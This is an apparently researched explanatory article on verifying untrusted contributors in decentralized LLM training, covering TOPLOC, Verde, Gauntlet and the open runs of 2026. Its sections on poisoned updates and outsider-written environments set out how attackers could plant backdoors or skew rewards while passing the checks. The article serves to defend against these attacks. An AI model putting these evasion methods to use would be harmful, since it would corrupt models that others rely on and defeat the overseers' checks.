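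The check can be up to 100 times faster than writing the text. A model writes one token at a time, and for each one the GPU has to fetch the model's weights from memory again. The host already has the whole text, so it can process all the tokens in a single pass. Cryptographic proofs offer a stronger guarantee but are far too slow. Ong and colleagues estimate that one such method would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, and another 18 days to check the proof.

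TOPLOC made no mistakes in the researchers' tests. When the worker and the host used the same model on different GPUs or with different software, at most 28 exponents differed. When the worker secretly added an instruction to the prompt, at least 67 differed, even if the instruction was only to praise tacos. When the worker used a different model, at least 125 differed.

The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ong and colleagues chose the limit of 38 after analysing some of the same measurements. They also tested each combination of GPUs on only 1,200 answers of 512 tokens, and zero false alarms in 1,200 is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.25%. At that rate, INTELLECT-2 could have had about ten false alarms in every step of 4,096 answers if validators had checked them all. Its answers were also often thousands of tokens long, so rounding errors could grow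 larger than in the tests. A host should recheck a failed answer on a second type of GPU before it expels the worker.

The fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A worker could have a small model write the answer, then run the large model over it once to produce a valid fingerprint. INTELLECT-2's check on token probabilities addresses this, because text written by another model contains many tokens to which the large model assigns very low probability. Ong and colleagues also expect trouble detecting subtler changes, such as slight fine-tuning or the use of 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic.

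None of the listed checks would detect a worker who generated ten genuine answers and submitted only their favourite. The submitted answer would have a valid fingerprint and normal probabilities, but the selection would distort what the model learns.

### Genuine answers with false rewards

A worker can also generate an answer honestly but report a false reward for it. The only check Jaghouar and colleagues list for rewards is that they fall within the limits, which would not catch a worker who reports 1 instead of 0.

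The training method compares each answer with the others to the same problem. In simplified form, it makes answer $i$ more or less likely in proportion to $r_i-\bar r$, its reward minus the average reward. If a worker scores all the answers to a problem and swaps the zeros and ones, this becomes

$$(1-r_i)-(1-\bar r) = -(r_i-\bar r),$$

so the model learns exactly the opposite of what it should. If a share $f$ of the workers do this, about $1-2f$ of the useful signal remains, or 80% when $f$ is 10%. This would slow training without ruining it. Selective lying could do more harm. For example, a worker could report honest rewards for mathematics but mark programs as correct only if they contain a particular security weakness.

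The host can easily prevent most of this by calculating the rewards itself. Comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution takes almost no computation, and mathematics made up 91% of INTELLECT-2's problems. For the programming problems, the host would have to run model-written code in its own sandbox, but it could do this for a random sample and confiscate the deposit of anyone it catches cheating.

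### How Verde settles a disagreement

In INTELLECT-2, the host did the training itself. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents a method from the company Gensyn for hosts that want to outsource the training too. The host gives the same training job to two or more providers and accepts the result if they all agree. If they disagree, a referee with little computing power works out which is wrong. The host gets the right result as long as at least one provider is honest.

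Suppose the job has 8,000 training steps. Each provider saves a copy of the model every 400 steps and sends the referee a hash of each copy, which is a short code that changes if any part of the model changes. The providers started with the same model, so if they finished with different ones, there must be a first saved copy at which their hashes differ. If it is the seventh, both providers repeat steps 2,401 to 2,800, saving a copy every 20 steps. They then repeat the 20 steps leading up to the first of these copies that differs, saving after each step. Each provider has repeated 420 steps, or about 5% of the job, and the referee has found the first step at which their results differ by comparing at most 60 pairs of hashes.

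Even one step of training a large model may be too much for the referee to repeat. The providers therefore list every operation in that step, such as each matrix multiplication, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first entry where their lists differ. If the providers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee can look it up in the host's description of the model. If they disagree about an input, the referee can check it against the hashes they already agreed on. If only the outputs differ, the referee performs that one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

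Verde tolerates many more dishonest providers than a vote does, because one honest provider can prove the others wrong:

| Share of dishonest providers | Wrong result from a majority of five | Wrong result from Verde with five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.86% | 0.001% |
| 60% | 68% | 7.8% |

With only two providers, a false result passes with probability $f^2$, as with simple duplication, but the host no longer has to start again after a disagreement.

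Verde works only if honest providers get identical results down to the last bit. Gensyn's software library, RepOps, ensures this by making every GPU add numbers in the same order, which slows training. On an A100 GPU, training a model with about a billion parameters took 67% longer than usual, so two providers together use about 3.3 times the normal computing time. On a T4, a GPU with less memory, training took 374% longer. RepOps also works only with 32-bit arithmetic and one GPU per provider. Large training runs use lower precision and many GPUs, so Verde could not yet have checked any of those in 2026.

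Verde checks only that a provider followed its instructions, so, like a reproducible build, it does not protect against a backdoor in the training script. Arun and colleagues also leave open how to pay providers for the extra work a dispute requires.

### Gauntlet pays for a lower loss

Verde would treat a provider who trained on twice the agreed amount of data as a cheat. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, take the opposite approach and pay such a provider more. Their system, Gauntlet, comes from the company Templar AI. In each round, every contributor trains on some text and sends an update, which is a list of proposed changes to the model's weights. A validator tests an update $\Delta$ by applying a small part of it to the current weights $\theta$ and measuring how much the loss $L$ falls:

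$$\text{score} = L(\theta)-L(\theta-\beta\Delta).$$

The validator can test the update without information about how the contributor produced it, and the arithmetic doesn't have to be exactly reproducible. The test uses only a small amount of text, so it takes far less computation than the training.

A single score is too noisy to rely on, so the validator ranks a few contributors against one another each round and adjusts their long-term ratings, much like chess ratings.

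Anyone can download the other contributors' updates, so a lazy contributor could copy a good one. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns different text to each contributor every round. The validator tests whether an update lowers the loss more on the assigned text than on other text. It records +1 if so and −1 if not, and keeps a running average. An honest contributor's average becomes positive, while a copier's stays near zero. Gauntlet multiplies this average by the rating, so the copier's total score also stays near zero.

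Gauntlet also discourages fake identities by paying in proportion to the square of the score. If scores rose in proportion to computing power, someone with ten GPUs would earn ten times as much from one account as from ten accounts with one GPU each.

In the first live test, strangers trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. The validators tested five contributors per round, and the run used the updates from the 15 contributors with the highest overall scores. The finished model and a conventionally trained model both scored 51.0 on a test of everyday reasoning, and their scores were within half a point of each other on two other tests.

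### Poisoned updates that score well

A contributor could also send an update that improves the model and plants a backdoor. The crudest attack would be a very large harmful update. Gauntlet scales all the updates to the same size before averaging them, so none can dominate. Scaling doesn't change an update's direction, though, so an update could still do harm.

For a small update, the score is approximately

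$$\beta\, g\cdot\Delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss on the test text rises fastest. The score therefore measures the update along a single direction, while a model with 1.2 billion weights can change in 1.2 billion independent ones. Suppose that an attacker turns an honest update by an angle $\varphi$ towards a second goal that has no effect on the test text. The score falls by a factor of $\cos\varphi$, while the part that serves the second goal has a length of $\sin\varphi$. At 30 degrees, the attacker loses only 13% of the score, and the harmful part is half as long as the whole update. The attacker could probably recover the 13% by training on more data.

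The test for copying wouldn't help, because the attacker does train on the assigned text. Averaging over 15 contributors weakens the harmful part of the attacker's update in each round, but the attacker can submit it again for thousands of rounds. If the backdoor depends on a rare trigger, the honest updates are unlikely to undo it.

This geometry shows that the score does not rule out an attack, but not how well one would work. Gauntlet compresses each update heavily and, in the first run, used only the sign of each averaged change, which might remove much of the harmful part. Lidin and colleagues do not report testing this, although they acknowledge that the mechanism may fail to detect some malicious contributors.

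Each contributor publishes updates in online storage that records the time. If someone later finds a backdoor, the host can use these records to find the attacker's first contribution and resume training from a copy of the model saved before it. The host then has to rerun every later step, because each one built on a poisoned model.

| Method | What the host compares | Extra computation | What can still pass |
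|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of each job | The results from two machines | At least as much again | A false result that both machines return |
| TOPLOC | The model's internal values | About 1% for the worker, and as little as a hundredth of the original work for the host | Text from elsewhere, selected answers and false rewards |
| Verde | The first operation on which providers differ | More than twice as much again | A false result if every provider is dishonest, or harmful instructions |
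| Gauntlet | The loss before and after an update | A few short tests per round | An update that lowers the loss and has a second effect |

### Training environments from outsiders

Contributors can also supply the problems. Jaghouar and colleagues invited everyone to write new training environments, and Prime Intellect has since opened the Environments Hub, a public collection of them. A training environment contains the task and the code that scores the answers, so a dishonest contributor can write the scoring program instead of having to trick the host's, as they would in a kernel contest.

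The host has to run this code, so it needs a sandbox. The tasks may also require running programs that the model wrote. INTELLECT-2 screened these programs and ran them in a sandbox on the workers' machines. Jaghouar and colleagues considered this sufficient for simple programming puzzles, but not for tasks that involve file access. With contributed environments, the workers' owners would also be running a stranger's code, and one harmful environment could reach hundreds of machines.

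An environment's author could replace it with a harmful version after it has been reviewed, as with add-ons on a build server. The host should therefore identify the environment and its packages by a hash of their contents.

Bad scoring code can get through the filters that training runs use to choose problems. In preparing INTELLECT-2, the researchers tested problems on a smaller model and kept those that it solved in one to four of eight attempts, since very easy and very hard problems teach little. Suppose that an environment ignores the answers and gives rewards by flipping a coin. About 63% of its problems would pass this filter:

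$$\frac{\binom81+\binom82+\binom83+\binom84}{2^8}=\frac{162}{256}.$$

INTELLECT-2's second filter, which skips a problem if all 16 answers earn the same reward, would help even less. Like the first filter, it checks whether the rewards vary but not why. It would skip a problem from the coin-flipping environment about three times in 100,000, but it would skip a genuine problem 72% of the time if the model solves that problem in 2% of attempts.

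The host can catch the coin-flipping environment by scoring the same answer several times. Consistent but harmful scoring is harder to find. For example, an environment might reward correct programs only when they use a library its author controls. A reviewer could check for this by scoring pairs of correct answers that differ in one respect, such as the library they use. The host can also train a small model on the new environment alone and test it on similar problems from another source. If the model's rewards rise during training but its scores on the other problems don't, it has learned something specific to the environment's scoring code.

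Ong and colleagues warn that someone could make honest machines fail the fingerprint check by searching for problems whose prompts cause unusually large rounding differences. A host that accepts problems from strangers should run each one on two types of GPU before it penalises any worker for failing on it.

### The largest open runs of 2026

A training run may be called open because anyone can contribute a machine to it, or only because anyone can follow its progress. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) and *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describe runs that strangers' machines could join. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) announces a much larger run on donated computing power, with its code, experiments and training logs open to the public.

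| | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B | Marin 535B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Announced in March | Described in July | Launched by 2 September |
| Parameters | 72 billion | 8.6 billion | 535 billion, with 23 billion in use at a time |
| Training text, in tokens | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion | 18 trillion (planned) |
| Whose machines | Anyone with eight B200 GPUs | Anyone with a suitable GPU and connection, plus the operator | Donated computing power |
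| Approximate operations | $5\times10^{23}$ | $3\times10^{22}$ | $2\times10^{24}$ |

The last row uses the common estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. By this measure, Marin's run is about five times as large as Covenant-72B's, which is about 18 times as large as Pluralis-8B's.

Covenant-72B used Gauntlet and received contributions from at least 70 accounts over the run. Lidin and colleagues treat this as a minimum number of participants because accounts can change hands. But one party can also hold several accounts, so the number of independent participants could be lower. On average, 24.4 contributors sent an update in each round and the run used 16.9 of the updates. It never used more than 20 in a round, so on average at least four of the seven or eight unused updates were surplus. The validator rejected the rest for reasons including failed checks, low quality and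 suspected copying, and the averages don't show how many were dishonest.

The main disruption Lidin and colleagues describe was a shortage of contributors, which forced them to extend the training schedule. The finished model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. *ImportAI 449* (2026) described it as a model that would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but was a little old-fashioned by 2026.

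Pluralis Research opened its Pluralis-8B run to much cheaper machines, mostly with consumer GPUs. It divided the model into seven consecutive parts, and each machine held only one. Over 40 days, 330 contributor machines took part, joining 669 times and leaving 607 times. The run achieved 63% of the efficiency of a conventional data centre, and its loss stayed close to that of a conventional run.

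Avraham and colleagues focused much of their effort on handling machines that fail or leave. Outsiders could hold only the five middle parts of the model, while the operator ran the first and last. Machines holding the same part had their weights averaged periodically. Only the operator's machines did the averaging, so a contributor who left partway through couldn't spoil it. A newcomer with an outdated copy spent 500 training steps catching up before its weights were included. In smaller experiments, training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in the averaging, and it recovered once the failing machines were gone.

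These measures offer less protection against a contributor who wants to cause harm. A service checks each machine's software when it joins, but the owner might change the software afterwards. Each machine monitors itself and leaves the run if it detects a serious fault, but a dishonest owner could disable this monitoring. The averaging gives more weight to machines that have processed more text, and each machine reports its own total. If 20 machines hold the same part and one claims ten times its true amount, its share of the average rises from 5% to 34%. The operator could compare these claims with the records of the programs that send out the work.

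Marin avoids all of these problems because it doesn't use strangers' machines. Outsiders can still look for mistakes in the code and follow the training as it happens. Before the run finished, the team also published a prediction of the model's score on Paloma, a standard benchmark, so anyone can compare the final score with a prediction the team couldn't change afterwards.
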